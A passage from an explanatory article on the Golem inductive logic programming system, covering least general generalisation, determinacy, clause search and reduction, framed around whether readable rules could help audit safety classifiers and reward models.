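# Golem-style rule induction as a way to audit safety classifiers and reward models

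## What Golem learns and what an audit needs

Golem is a machine-learning program that Stephen Muggleton and Cao Feng published in 1990. It takes labelled examples of a concept and facts about those examples, and produces a short list of logical rules that a person can read. Most classifiers that screen text today are neural networks, which decide by doing arithmetic on millions or billions of learned numbers. If a classifier instead used a short list of rules like Golem's, could a reader find its faults before anyone used it? The question is especially relevant to safety classifiers, which screen people's requests to AI systems and the systems' responses, and to reward models, which developers use to train those systems.

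### Facts, rules and coverage

Golem belongs to inductive logic programming (ILP), the branch of machine learning in which examples, background knowledge and learned hypotheses are all logic programs. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) introduces the field with an example about four people. Alice and Bob build lego for a living, while Claire and Dave are estate agents. Alice and Claire enjoy lego. Only Alice is happy, and the learner has to find a rule that explains who is happy.

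An ILP system receives all this in three parts. The background knowledge is a set of facts such as `lego_builder(alice)` and `enjoys_lego(claire)`. The positive example, a case that belongs to the concept, is `happy(alice)`. The negative examples, cases that do not belong, are `happy(bob)`, `happy(claire)` and `happy(dave)`. Each of these expressions is a literal, which is a predicate applied to its arguments. In `enjoys_lego(claire)`, the predicate is `enjoys_lego` and the argument is `claire`. The facts need not include Bob's dislike of lego, because ILP systems usually treat anything that does not follow from the facts as false.

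From this material a learner can build the rule

`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

Read aloud, it is "A is happy if A is a lego builder and A enjoys lego." The letter A stands for anyone at all, the sign `:-` for "if" and the comma for "and". A rule of this shape is a Horn clause, with a head before the sign and conditions after it. (Strictly, a Horn clause has at most one positive literal. In the rules here that literal is the head.)

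The coverage of a rule is the set of examples for which its conditions hold. A learner wants rules that cover the positive examples and leave out the negative ones. Cropper and Dumančić try six candidates on the four people:

| Conditions for `happy(A)` | People covered | Fits the labels? |
|---|---|---|
| `lego_builder(A)` | Alice, Bob | No, Bob is unhappy |
| `estate_agent(A)` | Claire, Dave | No, it misses Alice |
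| `enjoys_lego(A)` | Alice, Claire | No, Claire is unhappy |
| `lego_builder(A), estate_agent(A)` | nobody | No, it misses Alice |
| `lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A)` | Alice | Yes |
| `estate_agent(A), enjoys_lego(A)` | Claire | No, it misses Alice |

One candidate remains, and it is based on a single happy person. Alice may be happy because of a good salary, but no rule can mention salary if nobody supplied facts about it. Golem has the same limit because it does not create new predicates, as Nicoletti and Monard note in their guide to the program, *Learning Horn Clauses using the ILP System GOLEM*.

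The rules that Golem has learned from real data are longer. In 1992 Ross King and colleagues gave it pairs of drugs, with the more active drug first in each pair, and facts about the chemical groups at three positions on each molecule. One of the rules it learned has eight conditions. In Cropper and Dumančić's English version, drug A is more active than drug B when B has nothing substituted at positions 4 and 5 and a group with flexibility above 6 at position 3, while A's group at position 3 has a polarisability of 1, a hydrogen-donor value of 0 and less flexibility than B's. Readers need to know chemistry to judge whether this rule is right, even if they can follow its wording.

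### Weights that do not read as reasons

A neural classifier turns its input into a list of numbers, passes them through layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear functions, and outputs a score for each label. The multipliers are its weights, and training adjusts them until the scores match the training labels. Cropper and Dumančić observe that a neural learner given the four people above would produce a table of numbers that weight the features, or weight hidden features in a network with several layers. With three columns of data, a patient reader might still understand the table. In a large network, generally no single weight represents a condition such as "enjoys lego". If the network has learned the condition, it is spread over many weights, each of which also affects unrelated decisions.

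A safety classifier, or guard, labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. A developer typically places it before or after a chat system and blocks whatever it flags. Many guards are language models with extra training on labelled text. A guard outputs a label or a probability, sometimes with a category or a sentence of explanation. The same weights generate this explanation, and it may not describe the computation behind the label.

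A reward model gives a response a score. Developers train it on preferences, usually pairs of responses in which a person or another AI has marked the better one, and then use its scores to train another model. King's drug data also consisted of pairs with the better member marked. A score gives even less indication of the reason behind it than a label does. The reward model's faults also spread to the other model, because training pushes that model towards whatever raises the score, whether or not the developers intended to reward it.

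### A true pattern and a dangerous rule

A hidden generalisation is a pattern that fits the training labels but departs from the intended concept on other inputs. In a well-known case from the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods, a rule learner, produced the rule `HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)`. This means that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

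The rule was true of the records because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. But patients could die if hospitals used the rule to decide whom to send home.

The labels in this case correctly recorded who survived, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. Testing the model on held-back patients would not have revealed it either, because they came from the same records and had received the same care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that an insurer could properly use the asthma pattern, because insurers want to forecast deaths under the treatment patients actually get. Whether a generalisation counts as a fault depends on its intended use, which the training data do not record.

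### Three demands on an audit

People use "auditable" for several properties that don't always occur together. A rule can expose a fault in a classifier only if a person can read the rule, the rule determines the classifier's decision, and the reader can tell that the rule is wrong. The pneumonia project illustrates the difference because it met some of these conditions better than others.

The asthma rule has one condition, and a reader needs no training to follow it. But the readable models were all less accurate than the neural networks. On one dataset the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The team still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could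 fix that by changing one weight.

It is harder to say that the rule decided the network's predictions. The asthma rule came from the rule learner, while the strongest candidate for a clinical trial was a neural network. The team learned about a pattern in the records from the rule, and reasoned that a network trained on the same records must have learned it too. Caruana and colleagues write that it had "certainly" done so; Caruana later says "pretty sure". The inference is sensible, but the team did not confirm it by measuring the network.

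An auditor also can't conclude much from the absence of a rule. About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a different readable model on one of the old pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each curve. It showed the asthma pattern again. It also showed a lower apparent risk for patients with a history of chest pain and, in Caruana's later account, for patients with heart disease, presumably because they too reach care sooner and get more of it. The 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about either group. Caruana believes that the old network had learned both patterns. If so, a team that audited the network by reading the rules, and then corrected it for asthma, would have put it into use with the other two faults.

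The team knew of ways to repair the network for asthma, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they shelved the network because they could not tell what else needed repair. They worried, for example, that pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, which would make them look safe to send home.

Then there is the matter of noticing. Caruana remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule, and that is probably why the story has a happy ending: the rule clashed with something every reader already believed. The drug rule clashes with nothing that a lay reader believes. An invented rule for a safety classifier shows how a fault can get past a careful reader as well:

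`harmful(P) :- mentions(P, W), weapon(W).`

Golem could learn the rule "prompt P is harmful if it mentions some W and W is a weapon." This rule would fit the labels perfectly if every harmful prompt in the training set mentioned a weapon and no harmless prompt did. It would also flag a question about swords in a museum and let through a request for a poison recipe. A reader who had weapons in mind might well approve it, because nothing in the rule would remind them to consider poison.

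An audit requires that the rules it examines actually make the decisions. Golem's rules meet this requirement automatically when they are the classifier. If they instead describe a neural guard that learned from the same labels, someone has to check how often the rules and the guard agree, and on which inputs.

### From Plotkin's robot to Golem

The idea behind Golem is about twenty years older than the program. Sammut's *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming* traces it to a suggestion R. J. Popplestone made to Gordon Plotkin around 1970. Automatic theorem provers relied on unification, which finds the most general expression that is an instance of two others. Popplestone thought the reverse operation might be useful for learning. Given `happy(alice)` and `happy(erin)`, the reverse operation returns `happy(A)`, the most specific expression that has both as instances. J. C. Reynolds arrived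 at the same operation at about the same time.

Plotkin imagined a robot that explored its surroundings by sight and touch and generalised using what it already knew. This led to the relative least general generalisation (rlgg), the most specific clause that covers given examples, given the background knowledge. Golem builds its rules from it. Plotkin's version was hardly usable, because it could guarantee a clause of finite length only when the background knowledge consisted of plain facts, and Sammut calls even that computation intractable. Plotkin did not return to the subject after his doctorate.

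His thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, describes a program that found definitions in noughts and crosses and in family relationships. It also discusses the practical difficulties caused by a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which is a pure case of the hidden generalisation. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two generalisations differ only on emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

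*Efficient Induction of Logic Programs* (Muggleton and Feng, 1990) made Plotkin's method practical with Golem, which accepts background knowledge only as plain facts. Golem also requires its rules to be determinate, meaning that each new variable in a rule can take only one value once the earlier variables are fixed. *Inductive Logic Programming* (Muggleton, 1991) listed clauses that Golem had built in three working projects, on water levels in a U-shaped tube, a satellite's power supply and protein folding. The largest example set contained 1,612 examples, the largest background contained 5,408 facts, and each clause took less than 30 seconds on a workstation of the time. By 1992 Golem had a reputation as the only ILP system that could handle tens of thousands of examples.

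### Bottom-up and top-down

Golem learns bottom-up, by generalising from examples, while its main rival, FOIL, works top-down. Quinlan (1990) introduced FOIL in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, and Quinlan and Cameron-Jones compare the two systems in *Induction of Logic Programs*. Both look for a clause that covers some positive examples and no negative ones, set aside the positives it covers, and repeat until none remain. FOIL starts with a bare head, a rule with no conditions that covers everything, and adds conditions, called literals, until the clause covers no negatives. Golem forms the most specific generalisation of a few positive examples, then drops literals for as long as the clause covers no negatives.

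FOIL chooses each literal by a measure of information. If a partial rule covers n₊ positive and n₋ negative cases, then learning that one of them is positive is worth

I = −log₂( n₊ / (n₊ + n₋) ) bits.

When a new literal introduces no new variables, its gain is the number of positives it keeps times the fall in I. If we add a fifth person to the lego example, Erin, a happy lego builder who enjoys lego, the empty rule covers two positives and three negatives, so I is 1.32 bits. Adding `lego_builder(A)` leaves Alice, Erin and Bob, which lowers I to 0.58 bits and gives a gain of about 1.47 bits. Adding `enjoys_lego(A)` next removes Bob and completes the rule.

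FOIL chooses one literal at a time, which makes it fast but somewhat short-sighted. Muggleton, who was comparing FOIL with his own program, Golem, reports that the two were similarly efficient but that only Golem could learn to reverse a list or multiply integers. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones later added a version of determinacy to FOIL, crediting Golem, but made it a preference rather than a requirement.

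How each system handles a coincidence in the data matters more for an audit. Suppose Alice and Erin are left-handed, the three unhappy people are not, and the facts record this. In FOIL, `left_handed(A)` gains 2.64 bits, more than either lego condition, and removes every negative in one step, so FOIL would return "A is happy if A is left-handed." Golem would start from everything Alice and Erin share, including handedness and lego, then drop any conditions not needed to exclude the unhappy people. It could finish with the two lego conditions or with handedness alone, since either fits all five labels. A single left-handed estate agent among the negative examples would have ruled out the handedness rule in both systems.

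## How Golem generalises examples into one clause

Golem starts each rule from everything that a few positive examples have in common. To compute this, it needs a precise definition of "more general" and a way to keep the resulting clause short enough to handle.

### Ordering clauses by generality

A rule becomes more general if we remove a condition or replace a name with a variable. Subsumption covers both changes in one definition. "A if B and C" amounts to "A, or not B, or not C", so logicians can treat a clause as a set of literals, with a negation sign on each condition. A substitution, written θ, replaces variables with terms. A term is a name such as `alice`, a variable, or a function applied to other terms, such as `mother(alice)`. Clause C subsumes clause D if some substitution turns every literal of C into a literal of D:

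Cθ ⊆ D

Nicoletti and Monard illustrate this with two clauses about pictures:

`scene(X) :- on(X, Y, Z), circle(Y).`

`scene(picture1) :- on(picture1, ring, E), circle(ring), flat(E).`

If we replace X with `picture1`, Y with `ring` and Z with E, the upper clause becomes part of the lower one, so the upper clause is more general. It has no condition about flatness, which makes it easier to satisfy.

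A clause that subsumes another also implies it, but the reverse does not always hold. Muggleton (1995), in *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, gives an example in which `s(X)` stands for the number after X:

`nat(s(X)) :- nat(X).`

`nat(s(s(Y))) :- nat(Y).`

The upper clause means that the number after any natural number is also natural. Applying it twice gives the lower clause, so the upper clause implies the lower one, but it does not subsume it. To make the heads match, X has to be `s(Y)`, which turns the condition into `nat(s(Y))`, and the lower clause does not contain that condition. Plotkin (1970), in *A Note on Inductive Generalization*, chose subsumption because its theory was more manageable. He did not know whether a procedure for deciding implication between clauses could exist. Apart from trivial cases, the difference between implication and subsumption matters only for clauses that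 can apply to their own results, as the number clause can, so it does not matter for a rule such as "a prompt is harmful if it mentions a weapon".

### The least general generalisation

The least general generalisation (lgg) of two expressions is the generalisation of both that is less general than any other. Plotkin's method for two terms has three cases:

1. If the terms are identical, keep the term.
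2. If both apply the same function to the same number of arguments, keep the function and generalise the arguments pair by pair.
3. Otherwise write a variable, and write that same variable wherever the same two terms meet again in the same order.

The lgg of `p(g(a), a)` and `p(g(b), b)` is `p(g(X), X)`, because the pair (a, b) occurs twice and X replaces it both times. Using a new variable each time would give `p(g(X), Y)`, which also covers `p(g(a), b)` and so loses the fact that each example has the same term in both places. The first term in a pair comes from the first expression, so (a, b) and (b, a) are different pairs and get different variables. For example, when Nicoletti and Monard gave Golem `g(X, Y)` and `g(Y, X)`, it returned `g(A, B)`.

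Two literals have an lgg only if they share a predicate and are both heads or both conditions. For two clauses, the method compares every literal of one with every literal of the other and keeps each lgg that exists, with the rule about repeated pairs applying across the whole clause. Plotkin's opening example is about two bits of iron:

`melted(bit1) :- bit_of_iron(bit1), heated(bit1, 419).`

`melted(bit2) :- bit_of_iron(bit2), heated(bit2, 419).`

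The lgg is `melted(X) :- bit_of_iron(X), heated(X, 419)`. The temperature stays because it is the same in both examples. (Real iron melts at about 1,538°C; 419°C is roughly the melting point of zinc.) If someone had heated the second bit to 500°C, the condition would have become `heated(X, T)`, and the rule would have covered iron heated to any temperature. The method cannot express "at least 419" unless someone supplies a predicate for it.

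Clauses with several conditions of the same predicate also produce cross-pairs. Plotkin takes a two-square version of noughts and crosses with two winning positions. Position p1 has a cross on square 1 and a nought on square 2, and p2 has a cross on both:

`win(p1) :- occ(1, cross, p1), occ(2, nought, p1).`

`win(p2) :- occ(1, cross, p2), occ(2, cross, p2).`

Two conditions against two make four pairs, so the lgg has four conditions:

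`win(P) :- occ(1, cross, P), occ(N, cross, P), occ(M, Y, P), occ(2, Y, P).`

Here N stands for the pair 1 and 2, M for 2 and 1, and Y for nought and cross. The second condition requires a cross on some square, which the first already guarantees. The third requires some mark on some square, which the fourth guarantees. Plotkin's method removes such redundant conditions and leaves

`win(P) :- occ(1, cross, P), occ(2, Y, P).`

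A position wins if it has a cross on square 1 and anything on square 2, which Plotkin considers "fairly reasonable" given the evidence. This kind of deletion does not change what the clause covers, but it is slow for long clauses because each deletion needs a subsumption test. Two clauses, each with nine literals of the same predicate, give 81 literals to test.

### Putting the background into the clause

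An lgg can contain only what the two clauses contain. Suppose that one harmful prompt is about sarin and another is about ricin:

`harmful(p1) :- topic(p1, sarin).`

`harmful(p2) :- topic(p2, ricin).`

Their lgg is `harmful(P) :- topic(P, X)`, which covers every prompt that has a topic. Sarin and ricin are both poisons, but neither clause includes that fact. If we add `poison(sarin)` and `poison(ricin)` to both bodies, the lgg gains the condition `poison(X)`. Both conditions use the variable X because it replaces the same pair of terms, sarin and ricin, in each.

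The relative least general generalisation does this with the entire background. If K is the conjunction of all the background facts, then for two examples e₁ and e₂

rlgg(e₁, e₂) = lgg(e₁ :- K, e₂ :- K).

Every fact goes into both bodies, including facts about other examples. Nobody has to decide in advance which facts are relevant.

Nicoletti and Monard work through the calculation for two pictures, s1 and s2. In s1, a rectangle `a` lies on a square `b`, and `b` is to the left of a triangle `c`. In s2, a rectangle `f` lies on a triangle `e`, and a square `d` is to the left of `e`. Five predicates with two facts each describe the pictures, so each example becomes a clause with ten conditions. The clause for s1 is

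`scene(s1) :- on(s1, a, b), on(s2, f, e), left_of(s1, b, c), left_of(s2, d, e), rectangle(a), rectangle(f), square(b), square(d), triangle(c), triangle(e).`

The clause for s2 has the same body and the head `scene(s2)`. The two heads generalise to `scene(X)`, where X stands for the pair s1 and s2.

Ten conditions against ten make 100 pairs. In 80 of these the predicates differ, so no lgg exists. Each of the five predicates contributes 2 × 2 pairs, which makes 5 × 2² = 20 conditions in the body. The four for `on` are:

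| From the first clause | From the second clause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `on(s1, a, b)` | `on(s1, a, b)` | `on(s1, a, b)` |
| `on(s2, f, e)` | `on(s2, f, e)` | `on(s2, f, e)` |
| `on(s1, a, b)` | `on(s2, f, e)` | `on(X, Y, Z)` |
| `on(s2, f, e)` | `on(s1, a, b)` | `on(X1, Y1, Z1)` |

The other predicates follow the same pattern, so ten of the 20 conditions are unchanged background facts. They are true whatever X is, so removing them leaves ten conditions and doesn't change which examples the clause covers.

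Five of the remaining ten come from reversed pairs and contain variables such as X1, which stands for s2 and s1 in that order. X1 does not occur in the head. Together these five conditions require only that some picture somewhere has a rectangle on something and a square to the left of a triangle. Picture s1 always satisfies that, so they can go as well. Five conditions are left:

| Fact about s1 | Fact about s2 | Condition | Pairs behind the variables |
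|---|---|---|---|
| `on(s1, a, b)` | `on(s2, f, e)` | `on(X, Y, Z)` | Y: a, f; Z: b, e |
| `left_of(s1, b, c)` | `left_of(s2, d, e)` | `left_of(X, M, N)` | M: b, d; N: c, e |
| `rectangle(a)` | `rectangle(f)` | `rectangle(Y)` | Y: a, f |
| `square(b)` | `square(d)` | `square(M)` | M: b, d |
| `triangle(c)` | `triangle(e)` | `triangle(N)` | N: c, e |

As a rule, they read

`scene(X) :- on(X, Y, Z), left_of(X, M, N), rectangle(Y), square(M), triangle(N).`

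Under the induced rule, X is a scene if it has a rectangle on something and a square to the left of a triangle. The object under the rectangle is the square in s1 and the triangle in s2. The rule omits both details because Golem pairs `b` with `e` in the `on` facts but with `d` in the `left_of` facts, and it gives different pairs different variables.

Nicoletti and Monard gave Golem no negative examples here, so none of the five conditions was needed, and Golem returned `scene(X)`, which classifies everything as a scene.

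A coincidence survives generalisation if all the chosen examples share it. In another of Nicoletti and Monard's runs, Golem was learning to classify animals and combined two mammals with a third animal, which must have been the fish, judging by the result. The clause it printed contained `eggs(A, F), gills(A, F)`. The fish lays eggs and has gills, and the two mammals do neither, so the values for eggs and gills match in all three examples and get the same variable. Taken literally, the clause covers only animals whose two values match, which excludes every bird and reptile in the data. The generalisation step alone would have kept this coincidence, but Golem rejected the clause because it covered four negative examples.

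### How fast the clause grows

The same counting works for any background. Suppose that predicate p has m_p facts and Golem generalises n examples. Each example brings its own copy of the background, and each condition of the result comes from choosing one fact of the same predicate from every copy. There are m_p multiplied by itself n times ways to do this, so the number of conditions before any deletion is at most

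Σ_p m_p^n

where the sum runs over the predicates. For the two pictures it is 5 × 2² = 20. A third picture with five facts of its own would raise this to 5 × 3³ = 135.

Real backgrounds are much larger. With 100 facts of a single predicate, two examples give 10,000 conditions and three give a million. Muggleton's worst-case figure for three examples is 101³, or 1,030,301, because it counts the example itself along with the facts. Most of these conditions are redundant, but a program that follows the definition literally has to build them before it can discard them. Even two examples can produce too many conditions. The largest background in Muggleton's 1991 list of projects had 5,408 facts, and if they had all shared one predicate, two examples would have given more than 29 million conditions.

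### Cutting off an endless background

The clause can also be infinite. Plotkin's definition allows the background to contain rules as well as facts, and rules can generate infinitely many facts. For example, `nat(0)` and `nat(s(X)) :- nat(X)` imply `nat(0)`, `nat(s(0))`, `nat(s(s(0)))` and so on. A body that lists every consequence of the background is then infinitely long. Sometimes a short clause is equivalent to the infinite one, but Plotkin proved that a finite rlgg does not always exist. His thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, shows that two clauses always have an lgg when there is no background knowledge.

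Muggleton and Feng's first remedy was to limit the background to the plain facts that follow from the program in at most h resolution steps, where the user picks h. This set of facts is called an h-easy model. If each use of a clause counts as one step, h = 3 gives three facts in the number example, ending with `nat(s(s(0)))`.

A limit on steps does not always keep the model finite, because a single step can produce infinitely many facts. The clause `member(X, [X|Y])` means that X is a member of any list that begins with X, and there are infinitely many such lists. A finite model is therefore guaranteed only if every variable in the head of a background clause also occurs in its body.

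Because Golem accepts only plain facts, somebody has to prepare this list first. Muggleton reports that this requirement hampered a project in qualitative physics, which needed a large table of a simulator's behaviour. The list omits facts that take more than h steps to derive, so Golem cannot build conditions from them, however relevant they are.

### Determinacy, depth and degree

A finite background can still give a clause of a million conditions, so Golem also requires its clauses to be determinate, meaning that each new variable has only one possible value. In the picture example, if X is s1, then Y must be `a` and Z must be `b` in `on(X, Y, Z)`. The condition `on(X1, Y1, Z1)` is not determinate because X1 could be either picture. This requirement excludes the reversed conditions from the start.

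Golem's full restriction is called ij-determinacy, after two limits that the user can set. The limit i is the maximum depth of any variable in a clause. Variables in the head have depth 0, and any other variable has a depth one greater than the deepest earlier variable in the literal where it first appears.

The meaning of j is less settled. *Learning Restricted Horn Clauses*, by Nicoletti and Monard, compares the definitions in use. Muggleton and Feng originally used j to limit the degree of a literal, which is the number of other terms in it that together fix the value of a new term. Others use it to limit the number of arguments a predicate may have, and Muggleton's 1995 paper uses it to limit the number of variables in a literal.

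A sorting program shows the difference. In a survey that Muggleton wrote with Luc De Raedt, Golem is one of the systems that can learn quicksort from as few as six or ten examples. Quicksort takes the first item X of a list, splits the rest, T, into items that are larger than X and items that are not, sorts both parts and joins them:

`qsort([X|T], S) :- part(X, T, L1, L2), qsort(L1, S1), qsort(L2, S2), app(S1, [X|S2], S).`

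The clause is determinate because a list splits around X in only one way and each part has only one sorted order. L1 and L2 have depth 1, and S1 and S2 have depth 2. X and T together determine L1, so the degree is 2. The clause therefore satisfies Golem's default settings, in which i and j are both 2. If j limited the number of arguments, `part` would exceed the limit because it has four. Golem's behaviour also fits the original definition, because with default settings it learned a scene rule containing the three-argument predicate `on`.

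Determinacy shortens the clause because Golem can build the body outwards from the head instead of combining every fact with every other. Suppose the head has one variable and there are ten predicates, each of which takes one known value and returns one new value. The first round adds at most ten conditions and ten new variables. The second applies the ten predicates to those ten variables and adds at most 100 conditions, for a total of at most 110. If each predicate takes two known values, the second round has up to 11 values to choose from, and the limit rises to 10 × 11² = 1,210. These limits stay the same whether the background has a hundred facts or a million, and whether Golem generalises two examples or twenty.

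For fixed i and j, the length of the clause is therefore polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Kietz's *Some Lower Bounds for the Computational Complexity of Inductive Logic Programming* credits Muggleton and Feng with showing that finding one suitable clause then takes polynomial time. It also proves that this guarantee is unlikely to hold if either the depth limit or determinacy is removed.

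### A short rule that Golem cannot learn

The price is that Golem cannot learn some very simple rules. A standard test problem in the field, due to Ryszard Michalski, asks a program to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones by their cars. Muggleton, Santos and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2009), in *Towards a system based on asymmetric relative minimal generalisation*, give the target rule as

`eastbound(A) :- has_car(A, B), closed(B), short(B).`

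A train is eastbound if it has a car that is closed and short. Most trains have several cars, so in `has_car(A, B)` a single train A has several possible values of B, and Golem cannot use `has_car` at all. It can use `infront`, because only one car comes directly behind the engine and only one behind each car after that. From two eastbound trains, Golem's rlgg described the cars in order: the first is short and open and carries one triangle, the second is rectangular, and the third is closed and short. So Golem can express "the third car is closed and short" but not "some car is closed and short". Its clause would miss a train whose only closed, short car was the second. With i at the default of 2, Golem could not refer even to the third car, because that car's variable has depth 3.

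The invented rule `harmful(P) :- mentions(P, W), weapon(W)` has the same shape as the train rule, so Golem could learn it only if each prompt mentioned a single thing. The same problem arises in chemistry when the facts list atoms and bonds, since an atom usually has several bonds. King's drug data don't have this problem because they describe the group at each numbered position, and a position holds only one group. Muggleton also says determinacy was inappropriate for designing finite-element meshes, which engineers use to calculate stresses in a structure.

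Determinacy also makes Golem's clauses more like an ordinary table than they look. If every train has one third car, "shape of the third car" can be a column. Kietz cites a proof that, for clauses without functions or recursion, learning within fixed i and j is no more powerful than learning from such a table, which is only polynomially larger than the original facts. The remaining advantage of the facts is that they are more compact and may be easier for people to prepare.

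Muggleton and colleagues later developed a method that doesn't require determinacy. It builds the most specific clause for one example, then deletes the conditions that prevent the clause from covering another. The result is never longer than the starting clause, but unlike the rlgg, it depends on which example comes first. When the method started from the first of the two trains, the resulting clause still contained a car that was both closed and short. When it started from the second, the clause contained a closed car and two short cars but no car that was both, so deleting more conditions could no longer produce the target rule.

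## How Golem chooses a clause and deletes conditions

Golem has to choose which examples to group before it can form an rlgg. It then has to shorten the resulting clause, which usually has more conditions than it needs. A reader of the finished rule sees only what is left after both steps.

### The search for a clause

A hundred positive examples form 4,950 pairs, so Golem works from random samples instead of trying every combination. Nicoletti and Monard set out the procedure:

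1. Pick eight pairs of positive examples at random and form the rlgg of each pair.
2. Discard every rlgg that covers a negative example.
3. From the rest, keep the one that covers the most positives.
4. Pick up to eight positives that the clause does not cover, and form the rlgg of the current group with each of them in turn. Again discard the clauses that cover a negative and keep the one that covers the most positives.
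5. Repeat step 4 until coverage stops growing.
6. Delete the conditions that the clause does not need.
7. Remove the positives that the clause covers, and start again with those that remain.

The default sample size is eight, but the user can change it. By default, a clause may not cover any negative example that Golem checks, though a noise setting can relax this rule.

Discarding clauses in step 2 is safe. Muggleton and De Raedt point out in their survey that if a hypothesis covers a negative example, so does every generalisation of it. The rlgg is the most specific clause that covers a pair, so if it covers a negative example, every other clause that covers the pair does too, and the two examples need separate rules.

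The search doesn't depend on determinacy. Muggleton and colleagues planned to combine it with their own way of generalising examples, in a system called ProGolem. Santos describes the finished system in *Efficient Learning and Evaluation of Complex Concepts in Inductive Logic Programming*.

### Ten animals

Nicoletti and Monard print a full trace of Golem learning to classify ten animals. Each example pairs an animal with a class, so `class(a5, fish)` is a positive example and `class(a5, mammal)` is a negative one. There are ten positives and nine negatives:

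| Animal | Class | Covering | Milk | Warm-blooded | Eggs | Gills | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a4 | mammal | hair | yes | yes | no | no | reptile (a1 only) |
| a2 | mammal | none | yes | yes | no | no | |
| a3 | mammal | hair | yes | yes | yes | no | |
| a5 | fish | scales | no | no | yes | yes | mammal, reptile, bird |
| a6, a7 | reptile | scales | no | no | yes | no | mammal |
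| a8, a9 | bird | feathers | no | yes | yes | no | mammal |
| a10 | amphibian | none | no | no | yes | no | mammal |

Golem also had facts about habitat, which none of the finished rules use.

In the first round, seven of the eight sampled pairs contained animals of different classes. The rlgg of such a pair has the head `class(A, B)`, where B can be any class. The rlgg of the mammal a4 and the bird a8, for example, covers the negative example `class(a8, mammal)`. Only the two reptiles, a6 and a7, gave a usable clause. Golem tried eight times to add a third animal, but each resulting clause covered three to five negatives, so it kept the reptiles' clause and reduced it.

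Golem was a little lucky to find the reptiles. Only eight of the 45 possible pairs contain two animals of the same class, and every other pair gives a clause that covers a negative. If Golem draws eight different pairs uniformly at random, it has about an 18% chance of missing all the usable ones and finding no rule in that round, even though a rule existed for three of the classes.

After producing a rule for birds in the second round, Golem started the third from the mammals a1 and a2. Neither lays eggs, so their rlgg contained the condition `eggs(A, f)`, where f stands for false. At that point, the rule "A is a mammal if A lays no eggs" would have excluded all six negative examples for mammals, because the fish, reptiles, birds and amphibian all lay eggs. Golem then added a3, a mammal that lays eggs. This changed the condition to `eggs(A, D)`, which is true of every animal, and raised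 the clause's coverage from three mammals to four.

That left the fish and the amphibian. Golem formed their rlgg, reported that it had found no good hypothesis, and wrote both examples into its output unchanged:

`class(a5, fish).`

`class(a10, amphibian).`

`class(A, mammal) :- milk(A, t).`

`class(A, bird) :- has_covering(A, feathers).`

`class(A, reptile) :- has_covering(A, scales), gills(A, f).`

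The first two lines are bare facts. They fit the labels but apply only to a5 and a10, so another fish would get no class. Golem generalises from at least two examples at a time, so it cannot form a rule for a class with one member. Readers of such a list should count the bare facts as well as check the rules. Here the bare facts account for two of the ten positive examples.

### What reduction deletes

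Golem shortens clauses in two ways. One is functional reduction, which is mainly useful for rules that compute something. The user declares which arguments of each predicate are inputs and which are outputs. In a quicksort rule, the unsorted list is the input, the sorted list is the output, and the conditions form a chain from one to the other. A condition such as `length(T, N)` would be true, but if no other part of the clause uses N, the condition does not help produce the sorted list and Golem can delete it.

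A rule such as `scene(A)` or `class(A, bird)` has nothing to compute in this sense. Its final form depends on negative-based reduction, in which Golem deletes a condition if the clause still covers no negatives without it. Unlike Plotkin's removal of redundant conditions, which leaves a clause's coverage unchanged, this can make the clause cover many new cases, including cases unlike any of the examples.

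For each negative example n, let F(n) be the set of conditions in the clause that n fails. The reduced clause excludes n only if it keeps at least one member of F(n). Golem therefore needs a set of conditions that includes a member of every F(n), but would no longer do so if any condition were deleted.

The clause for the two reptiles has five conditions that could exclude a negative: the animal has scales, gives no milk, is cold-blooded, lays eggs and has no gills. Two of the negative examples are about reptiles:

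F(a1) = {scales, no milk, cold-blooded, lays eggs}

F(a5) = {no gills}

The fish a5 meets every condition except the one about gills, so that condition has to stay. A negative example like this, which fails only one condition, is a near miss. The mammal a1 fails four conditions, and any one of them is enough to exclude it. Golem kept the condition about scales and deleted the other three.

Golem is certain to keep a condition only if some negative example is a near miss, meaning that it fails that condition but satisfies all the others. If every negative example that fails the condition also fails another one, Golem may delete the condition, even if it is important to the intended concept.

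### Ten scenes

Nicoletti and Monard show the effect with a larger version of the scene task. The intended concept has two halves: a rectangle is on top of something, and a square is to the left of something. Five scenes are positive examples and five are negative:

| Scene | Label | What is on top | What is to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | positive | rectangle on square | square left of triangle |
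| s2 | positive | rectangle on triangle | square left of triangle |
| s3 | positive | rectangle on square | square left of triangle |
| s4 | positive | rectangle on line | square left of line |
| s5 | positive | rectangle on square | square left of line |
| s10 | negative | square on rectangle | triangle left of rectangle |
| s11 | negative | triangle on rectangle | rectangle left of square |
| s12 | negative | line on rectangle | rectangle left of square |
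| s13 | negative | rectangle on line | line left of square |
| s14 | negative | line on rectangle | square left of rectangle |

The choice by coverage works well here. Scenes s1 and s3 both have a rectangle on a square that is itself to the left of a triangle, and a clause with all that detail covers only those two scenes. Scenes s1 and s4 share nothing except the two halves of the concept. Their rlgg is

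`scene(X) :- on(X, Y, Z), left_of(X, M, N), rectangle(Y), square(M).`

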